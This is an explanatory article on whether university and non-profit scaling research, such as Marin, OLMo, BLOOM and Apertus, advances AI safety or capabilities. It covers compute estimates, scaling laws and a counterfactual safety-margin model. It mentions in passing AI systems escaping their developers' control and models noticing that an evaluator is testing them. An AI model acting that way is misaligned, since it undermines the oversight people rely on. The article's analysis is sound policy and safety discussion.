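# Does academic participation in frontier scaling research help or hurt AI safety?

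## Scaling research, universities and what the question asks

Scaling research covers training ever larger AI models, improving the methods for training them, and measuring how their performance changes with more parameters, data and computation. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of this work and keep most of the results private. Universities and non-profit laboratories do some of it on a far smaller scale and usually publish what they find.

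Researchers disagree about whether this public work makes AI safer, meaning that it lowers the chance of severe harm from systems that escape their developers' control or from people who misuse them. Defenders say that outsiders cannot check companies' claims, or work out how to control advanced models, unless somebody trains large models in public view. Critics answer that published training methods help everyone, including careless developers, build more capable systems, and feed a race between companies and between countries. A single project can easily have both effects, so the dispute is largely about which is larger and what would have happened if the university had stayed out.

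### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first.

Pretraining is the long first stage that turns the random function into a useful one. A program runs a batch of text through the model and computes an error called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, makes all the changes together, and repeats the step with the next batch.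 *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives figures for the largest run so far at Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024 and now has non-profit funding. Each step processed 46.1 million tokens and the whole run 18 trillion, so there were about 390,000 steps. Developers save complete copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining.

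The training text needs a lot of preparation. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. They removed duplicate documents, which cut 2.13 trillion tokens, and then documents that overlapped with the tests they planned to use later, since a model trained on the answers would score too well. They sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to draw on each group.

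*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training broadly as everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and further training on example answers. Developers use this stage to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Safety researchers who find a worrying behavior in a finished model want to know which of the two stages produced it, but they can rarely tell from the final parameters alone.

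### How error falls with size, data and computation

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the five constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to the results (they still argue over the fitted values). To see how the formula behaves, take α = 0.3 as a round number. Ten times as many parameters then multiply the second term by 10^−0.3, or about one half. The next halving takes ten times as many again.

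So progress by scaling is expensive but fairly predictable, and a team can forecast the results of an expensive run from a series of cheap ones. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says Marin's scaling laws can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a correct forecast of it doesn't show at what size a model will be able to break into a computer network or notice that an evaluator is testing it.

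The amount of computation depends on the same two quantities. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way from input to prediction, which makes 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Working out how the parameters should change costs about twice as much again, another 4. Training computation is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

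This leaves out some operations whose cost grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for most comparisons. One adjustment matters. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and only the active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through, count towards N. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion are active. For that run the rule gives

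6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The rule closely matches the compute Dial reports for two earlier Marin runs. For the run with 16 billion active parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 0.96 × 10^23 FLOP and Dial reports about 10^23. For the run with 2 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, both figures are 1.2 × 10^23.

The two formulas show why even modest scaling research has practical value. With a fixed budget C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, because N × D cannot exceed C / 6. Substituting D = C / 6N into the loss formula and minimizing gives the condition α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β. At that point, the same small percentage increase in either size or data would reduce the loss equally. A developer who knows the constants can calculate this point on paper, and one who has them wrong will waste part of the budget. A university that publishes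 better constants therefore slightly helps every developer who reads them, whatever that developer intends to build.

In a mid-2026 summary, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 200 times the Marin run's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 200-fold increase takes a little over three years. The true gap is probably wider by now, because the estimate covers only runs that outsiders know enough about to assess.

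However, capability depends on more than computation. Feuer reports that a Marin model called Snowball beat an older Marin model on the set of tests the older one launched with, using about a tenth of the computation. Better methods can make up for a lot of hardware. This makes academic models more relevant to safety than their size suggests, but it also makes the methods behind them more useful to companies.

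### The gap between universities and companies

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies, and the remaining two are classed as "other". Epoch AI compiles the underlying database by hand, choosing models for advances in the state of the art, historical importance or citations, so the list may well omit university models that few people cite. Even so, it is hard to attribute a gap of 87 to one to how the models were selected.

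Universities produced the largest number of notable AI models each year until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024). For 2023, the brief lists 51 from industry and 15 from academia. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so counts published in different years don't match exactly. The brief puts industry's advantage in computing power at more than a thousand to one. That fits purchases at the time. Princeton announced an order for 300 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, in the same week that Meta announced one for 350,000.

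More recent estimates suggest that the difference is still of that order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. Marin had 768 GB200s, which are newer and faster chips, for its largest run. If one GB200 does the work of three H100s, which is a rough assumption, OpenAI had over 700 times as much computing capacity as Marin. About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to serving users, so the ratio for research and training alone is about 380. No university has the money to match this. A November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year.

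These ratios affect how many experiments each side can run, as well as the size of the biggest model it can train. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company can try hundreds of variations on an idea at a scale where a university can try one or two. Companies are therefore more likely to find a given training improvement by themselves eventually, and how much a university's publication changes depends largely on that likelihood.

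No university trains a frontier model, if that means a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Academic groups participate in frontier research in a looser sense, by training models large enough to share some of the behaviour of frontier systems or by producing knowledge that frontier developers can use.

### Four kinds of participation

The most visible kind is training models. A university or non-profit collects data, obtains chips and produces a new set of parameters. Marin does this, as does Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the OLMo models.

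Inventing training methods is a separate activity that doesn't require a large model of one's own. A new design for part of the network, a better way of updating parameters or a better data filter can start with small experiments. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) presents institute director James Landay's view that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI came from published research that other groups could examine and build on. His examples include mixture-of-experts routing and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer came from Google, so these examples support the value of publishing, wherever the researchers work.

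Other researchers measure scaling. They train a series of models that differ in size or quantity of data, keep everything else as equal as possible, and fit a curve to the results. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of models largely for such comparisons. This work produces a general claim about models, and the individual models are often too small to be useful as tools.

Some academics study finished models, usually ones trained by a company. They test the models for dangerous abilities, look for the internal mechanisms behind an answer, or try to break the safeguards. This work depends on scaling research that others have done, but it is not itself scaling research. Much academic safety work is of this kind.

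These categories overlap in practice. Before the 535B run, the Marin team fitted a formula that sets the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) from the number of tokens, the width of the network and the batch size. They published the formula with its constants. It is both a measurement of scaling and a recipe that any other developer can adapt. A single verdict on "academic participation" would have to average over activities that differ greatly in how much they add to safety and to capability.

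### Open-weight, fully open and openly developed models

Publication is also a matter of degree. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for an AI safety course at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes models that people can use only through a company's interface, models whose weights anyone can download, and models that also come with their training data and code. Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, calls the last kind open source. "Fully open" is clearer, since companies often say "open source" when they mean only the weights. Marin goes further and works in public while a model is still in training.

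| Grade | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through a website or programming interface | Claude, GPT |
| Open-weight | The trained parameters, to run and modify | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi |
| Fully open | The parameters, the training data and the code | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM |
| Openly developed | All of that, and also plans, logs, experiments and failures during the work | Marin |

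Some models fall between grades. Nvidia, for example, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models but holds some back, which puts them between open-weight and fully open.

With the weights alone, a researcher can run a model on private machines, retrain it for a new purpose and examine its internal activity, but cannot trace a behaviour to its origin. In the Stanford HAI article, Landay calls such a release "open distribution" and says it rules out, for example, studying how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Full openness makes that study possible in principle, because researchers can search the data, change one thing, train the model again and compare the results. Few groups can afford to do this with a large model, however, because training it again costs as much as training it the first time.

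Open development also makes the order of events public. Before a large Marin run, the team publishes a forecast of the final loss and then shows the actual loss live, so nobody can adjust the forecast afterwards to fit the outcome. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call this an "open lab" and list the experiments, settings and training logs among the things it makes public. The public record includes failures. Dial reports, for instance, what happened in one small test model when the learning rate for one component was raised. The largest sudden jump in a training signal was about 6 times the median at the normal rate, about 60 times the median at 1.2 times that rate, and about 700 times the median at 1.4 times that rate. A student can learn from this how training goes wrong, and a rival developer can use it to avoid a failed run.

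Most companies are moving in the other direction. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the Stanford HAI survey, developers released 80 without the training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence. Fully open models are therefore scarce, which makes each one more valuable to researchers who need its data. It also makes the documentation more likely to contain something a competitor did not already know.

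### What would count as helping or hurting

Whether academic work helped or hurt safety depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Knowing that safety researchers used an academic model, or that a company used an academic method, is not enough to establish that effect. The benefit is small if the researchers could have used another model. The harm is also small if the company would have found the method itself within a month.

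The comparison also needs a measure, and differential progress, which means progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities, is better than a count of safety results. Such a count would favour any project that produced a safety result, however much it also advanced capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a toy model of this idea by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. On a single scale of capability, an actor's safety range is the highest level it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Development is safe if and only if the safety range is above the capability frontier. Safety research raises the range, and general AI research raises the frontier.

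The other two elements are risk evaluation, which tracks and forecasts both levels, and capability restraint, which is the ability to stop or slow down when evaluation shows that the frontier is about to overtake the range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evaluation loses much of its value without restraint, because knowing that a system is unsafe helps little if nobody can hold it back. Academic work might affect any of the four elements. An independent test of a company's claims would improve risk evaluation. Releasing a model's weights weakens restraint for that model, since nobody can recall the copies.

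Carlsmith's model concerns one actor, but a university that publishes its research affects many. The university's own frontier hardly matters when its largest model used 1/200 as much computation as the largest known run. The effect of its results on the frontiers and safety ranges of companies, and of anyone else who downloads its work, matters more. This effect can differ between actors. A large company may gain a useful safety technique but little capability from an academic paper, while a small group with no safety staff may gain a model it could never have trained.

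Academic scaling research could also affect safety indirectly, by speeding up development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from models at each level of capability before the next level arrives. If, to use invented figures, safety research adds 1 point a month to the safety range and each level normally lasts 12 months, it adds 12 points per level at normal speed and only 6 at double speed. If academic methods speed up the whole field, this loss has to be subtracted from whatever the same academics' safety results add.

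The argument holds "all else being equal", which may not be the case. The same paper also gives the opposing case, that more capable systems give alignment researchers more realistic things to study and may do part of the research themselves. In the example above, safety research would have to yield 2 points a month instead of 1 to make up the loss. Much of the disagreement about academic scaling work is over whether better models improve safety research that much, which is an empirical question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about states racing to build AI as capable as the most competent humans, so applying their reasoning to universities also assumes that university work noticeably changes the overall pace.

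### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are all made up. No one can measure a safety range or a capability frontier in points, so real evidence has to come from indirect measures, such as whether an experiment could have used a different model or how soon companies adopted a method.

Suppose that without any academic project, the leading company would have a safety range of 52 and a capability frontier of 50 a year from now. Project A publishes an efficient training method and some safety findings, adding 6 points to the frontier and 3 to the range. Project B releases a model that safety researchers badly need but companies learn little from, adding 3 points to the frontier and 6 to the range.

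| | Safety range | Capability frontier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| With project A | 55 | 56 | −1 |
| With project B | 58 | 53 | +5 |

Both projects advance safety research and capabilities, but project A takes the company from a safe position to an unsafe one, while project B widens its safety margin. An accurate list of project A's safety papers would therefore give the wrong impression of the project's overall effect on safety.

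Suppose that another laboratory was about to publish A's training method anyway. Without the project, the frontier would have reached 56 with the safety range still at 52, a margin of −4. With the project, the margin is −1. The company is in an unsafe position either way, but project A now improves the margin by 3 points, even though the project itself is unchanged. The reverse can happen to project B. If its safety results were coming from elsewhere anyway, the margin would have been +8 without the project and is +5 with it. This loss of 3 points is much less serious than the same loss from a margin of +2, because the margin stays above zero.

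Usually nobody knows whether someone else would have published, so the estimate has to use probabilities. Let s be what a project adds to the safety range and c what it adds to the frontier. Let q be the chance that others would have produced the safety result in time, and p the chance that they would have produced the capability result. The expected change in the margin is

(1 − q) × s − (1 − p) × c

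For project A, with s = 3, c = 6 and q = 0, this is positive only when p is above one half. So two people who agree on what project A found can still disagree about whether it did good, if only one of them thinks the companies were close to the same method. The companies' large advantage in experiments is a reason to set p fairly high for training methods. It is weaker evidence about q, which depends on how much safety research the companies do and how much of it they publish.

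The effect also depends on timing. Suppose the other laboratory would have published A's method three months after A did. The project then makes the margin worse for those three months (−1 instead of +2) and better afterwards (−1 instead of −4). This assumes that the early start has no lasting consequences. If developers use the three months to find the next improvement sooner, the frontier stays ahead of where it would have been, and some of the harm persists after the other laboratory would have published.

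## University and non-profit projects that train large models in the open

### EleutherAI and BigScience, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020 but did not release its weights. That July, a few volunteers on the chat service Discord began trying to build an open equivalent under the name EleutherAI. They had almost no money, but Google lent them its AI chips, called TPUs, through a free programme for researchers. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on 402 billion tokens. Its training took about 1/20 of the computation used for GPT-3, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The licence let anybody modify GPT-J, and some people reportedly did so for criminal purposes.

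GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. It has 20 billion parameters and was trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. After that EleutherAI, which became a non-profit institute in 2023, largely gave up competing on size. Its 16 Pythia models, released that year, range from 70 million to only 12 billion parameters. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model and trained them all on the same text in the same order so that researchers could compare them fairly. The company Stability AI supplied the chips. Pythia added very little to what people could do with open models, but safety researchers used it heavily.

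BigScience was a much larger effort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, coordinated more than 1,000 researchers from universities, companies and public institutes. The French state contributed an estimated €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. From March to July 2022, the project used 384 chips to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers released the weights, code and much of the data, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. They also published a running log of failures and let anyone follow the training as it happened, four years before Marin's largest run.

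BLOOM was as big as GPT-3, but it was trained on too little data for its size. In the month that training began, DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation should use roughly 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM used about 2. With D = 20N, the computation rule becomes C = 120 × N², so BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. If the result had come out a few months earlier, BigScience could probably have used the same chips to train a better model a third of the size. DeepMind worked mostly with English text, though, so the best ratio for BLOOM's 46 languages may differ. BigScience was a temporary workshop from the start, and it produced no successor to BLOOM on the same scale.

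### OLMo and OMAI

Ai2 is a permanent institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014. It had roughly 200 staff in early 2026. It released its first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. Weights & Biases' *Allen Institute for AI Releases OLMo* lists at least 2 trillion training tokens and more than 500 checkpoints for each model.

The next generation reached 32 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion tokens in 2025. Ai2's *OLMo 2* describes the largest version as the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. GPT-4o mini was then eight months old and was OpenAI's cheap model, not its best one. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025, again with up to 32 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert, who led much of the post-training and writes the newsletter Interconnects, later judged in its article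 *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "obviously" far from the frontier in performance, even compared with others of their size. Lambert also judged that fully open recipes for post-training were about as far behind as they had ever been.

The releases are complete enough for outsiders to repeat the work. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with Google's software and chips. Their copy matched the original on both training loss and held-out measures. A missing setting or an undocumented filter would probably have caused a difference. But the researchers who had the chips to do this worked at Google, and they wanted to test Google's own training system.

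Ai2's largest grant for this work funds OMAI (Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded the project $152 million over five years in August 2025. Nvidia's share is $77 million, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Noah Smith, who works at both Ai2 and the University of Washington, leads the project, with partners at four universities. Its cluster of Nvidia chips began operating in May 2026. The $152 million is a lot for academic computing, but it would cover only about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026.

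The institute lost much of its leadership in the same year. Chief executive Ali Farhadi announced in March 2026 that he was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi, chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and two senior researchers then joined Microsoft, as GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported. By mid-May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. They work in a group whose stated aim is "humanist superintelligence". Lambert also left Ai2, but not for Microsoft.

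The series continued despite these departures. In March Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a new design that in some cases needed about half as much training data, along with its weights, checkpoints and training code. In October it published a new training system that scales to models of a trillion parameters or more. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, built on a shared recipe as a modern counterpart to Pythia. Ai2 still trains models from scratch, but a year after Olmo 3 it had not released its next large generation, and several leading OLMo researchers had left.

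### Apertus

Apertus is the clearest case of a publicly funded academic model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The money and chips came from a national programme with about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer.

The larger of the Swiss team's two models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters and was trained on about as many tokens. It was the company's second-largest model when it was released in July 2024, a little over a year earlier. The Swiss team followed stricter rules, leaving out websites whose owners had refused AI training, even where it had collected the text before the refusal. It released the weights, checkpoints, code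 and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

### Marin

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. Liang is a professor there and co-founded Together AI and Simile AI, according to his speaker's biography for the conference talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026). Google's free programme for researchers provided the computing power, as it had for EleutherAI. The project's first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's July 2024 release, with a fully open model. Marin 8B came out in May 2025, and Hall reports that it equalled or beat the Llama model on 16 of 19 tests.

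The team nearly failed to train the next model, which had 32 billion parameters. Only one person worked on Marin full-time, and the model ran on spare chips that Google could take back at any moment. The team had largely guessed at the settings, and the loss began to spike without warning. They changed how part of the network normalises its signals, moved to a more reliable block of older chips and finished the run. Hall concluded that the project could go no further with one full-time employee and borrowed hardware.

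Marin then moved to Open Athena, a non-profit that David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher and two others had founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI capabilities to universities. Over the following year the full-time staff grew from one to ten. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) notes that all the full-time engineers are now Open Athena employees. Marin still has ties to Stanford, but it is now organised as a non-profit laboratory rather than a university project.

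The team of ten trained two mixture-of-experts models on Google's chips. Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, was the first to get serious post-training. Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The estimate is based on Snowball being about as good as GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025, nearly fifteen months before Snowball. Snowball's average rank across all the tests was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better. Ranks must differ by 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the results support only the claim that the two models are about equal. The team chose the tests itself but published its rules for choosing and scoring them so that others can check. The comparison left out larger models and closed models, which are further ahead of Snowball.

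Snowball was also the first Marin model to which people outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially, with contributions from the University of California, Berkeley, and a German supercomputing centre. Anyone could inspect Marin before then, but its own staff and Stanford colleagues had done nearly all the work.

The 535-billion-parameter run depended on a year of computation paid for by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the family charity of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang. Marin received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on 15 July 2026, had to move its whole software system over from Google's chips, and started training in August. Dial gives the plan as about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Pretraining finished on 5 November, more than three weeks before the date Open Athena had announced. No price for the gift has been published, but at an assumed $4 per chip-hour,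 80 days on 768 chips would cost about $6 million.

The December deadline shaped the model's design. Dial explains that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is the best available, while one meant to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality drops. Marin's model is the second kind, so the team avoided untested designs that might have improved it but could also have ruined the run. The team also chose a fairly conventional architecture so that outsiders' findings about reinforcement learning would carry over.

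Marin published its forecast and the live loss as usual, along with the design and the data recipe. Open Athena calls this the largest "open and live" training run in history, which is true by total parameters. Apertus used about two and a half times as much computation, though its Swiss team did not work as publicly.

### The distance from the frontier

Total parameter counts are a poor guide to how these projects compare with companies, since some of the models are mixtures of experts. The table uses the 6 × N × D rule to estimate the compute of each final training run and compares it with a much larger run from around the same time. The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate.

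| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Larger run | Share of the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 | GPT-3 (2020), 3.2 × 10^23 | 1/20 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Google's PaLM (2022), 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/6 |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4 (2025), 5 × 10^26 | 1/80 |
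| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 1/430 |
| Marin (2026) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 1/200 |

BLOOM came closest to the frontier. In 2022, a large public grant could still buy a sixth of the computation Google had used for its biggest known model. Marin's 2026 run used about as much computation as that Google model. Marin should get far more out of it because methods have improved, so the gap in ability is smaller than the gap in computation. Still, the worry that an academic model might be among the most dangerous in the world was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. What other developers can learn from these projects matters more today.

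Ai2 estimates that exploratory work, rather than the final training run, in some cases uses 82% of the computation in a training effort. Companies keep most of these experiments private, while Ai2 and Marin publish many of theirs.

### Who pays

Only Apertus is entirely academic. BigScience involved many universities and used a public supercomputer, but a company coordinated it. EleutherAI, Ai2 and Open Athena are non-profits that have relied on companies, or on a company founder's money, for much of their computing power.

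| Project | Type | Main source of money or computation | Dependence on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Volunteers, then a non-profit | Google, CoreWeave, Stability AI | High |
| BigScience | Academic and company researchers | French public supercomputer | Hugging Face's staff |
| OLMo | Non-profit | Paul Allen's estate, NSF, Nvidia | Partial |
| Apertus | Academic | Swiss public funds | Low |
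| Marin | Non-profit, began at Stanford | Google's chips, then the Huang Foundation | High |

Ai2 also takes company money for other work, including about $5 million from Google, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for climate modelling (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face had roughly tripled the free storage it gives the institute, to nearly two petabytes.

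A donor can affect the research without asking for a particular result, because the type and number of chips it donates, and how long they are available, determine what a team can attempt. Donors also have their own interests. Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations train models than if only a few giant customers do and then design their own chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, gives this as Nvidia's financial reason for supporting open models, and calls Huang's resignation as the company's chief executive a major setback for open models in the United States. Marin's logs and Ai2's data can still be checked just as easily, but donations make these laboratories less independent of the industry than the word "non-profit" suggests, and they might find it awkward to conclude that everyone should train fewer large models.

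### Why such projects struggle to last

Cost is the obvious difficulty. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a laboratory with a flat budget falls further behind every year, however well it is run. Hilf told GeekWire that Ai2's board has to ask whether keeping pace with the technology giants is the best use of charitable money.

Funding also tends to come in short commitments. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen planned before his death, had switched from providing an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals, and that this contributed to the departures. Marin's gift covers one year. OMAI's five years are unusually long for the field, but a team that wants to train a new model every year needs to know it will have chips for the model after next.

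Staff are harder to replace than chips. People who have trained a large model at a non-profit have the skills that companies pay most for, and companies can also offer them bigger models to work on. When only a handful of people understand the training system, a few resignations can stop a project. Hall recalls that when Marin had one full-time employee, it was impossible to take a holiday out of contact. Companies that release open models also lose people and change course, as Meta did with Llama, so non-profit status doesn't fully explain these problems.

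In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert proposes that many companies share the cost of a common set of open models. He expects a competitive model to soon cost billions of dollars rather than millions. A company that can build one would then earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away, so fewer companies would release their best work. Meanwhile, he expects more businesses to depend on open models and worry about their supply. Each could afford a tenth or a fiftieth of a training run. In return, members would get early access and influence over choices such as model size.

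The weak point of a consortium is that a company can wait and download the finished model for free. Companies have reason to join only if early access and a say in the design are worth millions of dollars a year to each of them, and Lambert offers no evidence yet that they are. Lambert worries instead that a committee would try to please everybody, when training a good model takes a single team with a clear aim. Nvidia already supports a coalition around its Nemotron models, which avoids both problems because one company pays and decides. But Nvidia could withdraw if its open models began to compete with its biggest customers, or if it decided to keep its chips for a closed model of its own.

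A consortium would make open projects less dependent on any single donor but tie them more closely to industry as a whole. It would also aim much nearer the frontier than Olmo or Marin do, so it would help both safety research and other developers more.

### New shared efforts

Governments and universities are also pooling computing power. The US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to chips and data, began as a pilot in January 2024 with large donations from Nvidia, Microsoft and others. In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for the programme, offering up to $35 million over five years. The money is for coordination and user support, and would not cover a large training run.

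On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a computing consortium of 15 universities in ten states, including Texas at Austin, Vanderbilt and Kentucky. Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*, quotes Kentucky's president as saying that the members have already invested $1 billion between them. This is past spending by 15 separate institutions, so a single project would not necessarily have $1 billion worth of chips available. The consortium's stated purpose is scientific research in general, and it has announced no plan to train a large language model.

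Project Tapestry plans to have institutions in different countries train a shared model without handing over their data. It is run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Each site trains its own copy on local text and sends only the updated parameters, which the project merges into a common model. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports a first trial, completed on 1 September 2026, with BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. Merging half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had faster hardware, finished early and took in only a couple of updates from its partner, so the two sites barely learned from each other for much of the trial.

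In a result relevant to alignment, the trial also showed that further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The organisers plan to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. They would attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if they find the chips, data and money.

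## The argument that open academic work helps safety

The case for training large models in public rests on four premises:

1. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, needs access to large models and to information about how developers trained them.
2. Companies will not give outsiders enough of this access.
3. Universities and non-profits can build models close enough to the frontier to be informative.
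4. What they learn reaches the people who build frontier models.

The argument fails if any of these premises is entirely false. For example, an excellent open model does little for safety if no frontier developer learns from the work done on it. In the expression (1 − q) × s − (1 − p) × c, the premises are reasons to think that s, the safety gain, is large and that q, the chance of getting it anyway, is small. They don't address the harm from advancing capabilities, so somebody can accept all four and still think that a project does more harm than good.

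### EleutherAI's case for releasing a large model

EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy made an early version of the argument in *Why Release a Large Language Model* in 2021. He argued that some important safety research is possible only with large models. Interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside a model that produce its answers, requires access to the model's weights. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, also appear only in larger models. Because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, Leahy was confident that models of its size could not cause one. He wanted researchers to study them before more dangerous models arrived. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, he said the group's biggest influence would be to let academics study such models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry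 labs".

Leahy also argued that a release would do little harm. He guessed that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage by showing that anyone with enough money could build such a model by a simple method. OpenAI had estimated its own lead over imitators at about six months at best, and Leahy listed six other large models that companies and institutes had announced. In effect, he was claiming that p, the chance that others would have produced the same capability, was close to 1. The list is good evidence about well-funded developers, but weaker evidence about people who could never have paid for a training run and who received a finished model for free. Leahy replied that a tiny share of dangerous actors does nearly all the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

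However, EleutherAI would not have released a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy's example was one quadrillion parameters, which is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and over 350 times the size of Kimi K3, one of the most powerful open-weight models of 2026. The figure therefore doesn't help with any decision a developer has faced since. The reasoning behind it is more useful, because it implies that the case for release is good when other people already know what such a model can do, and gets weaker as a project approaches the frontier.

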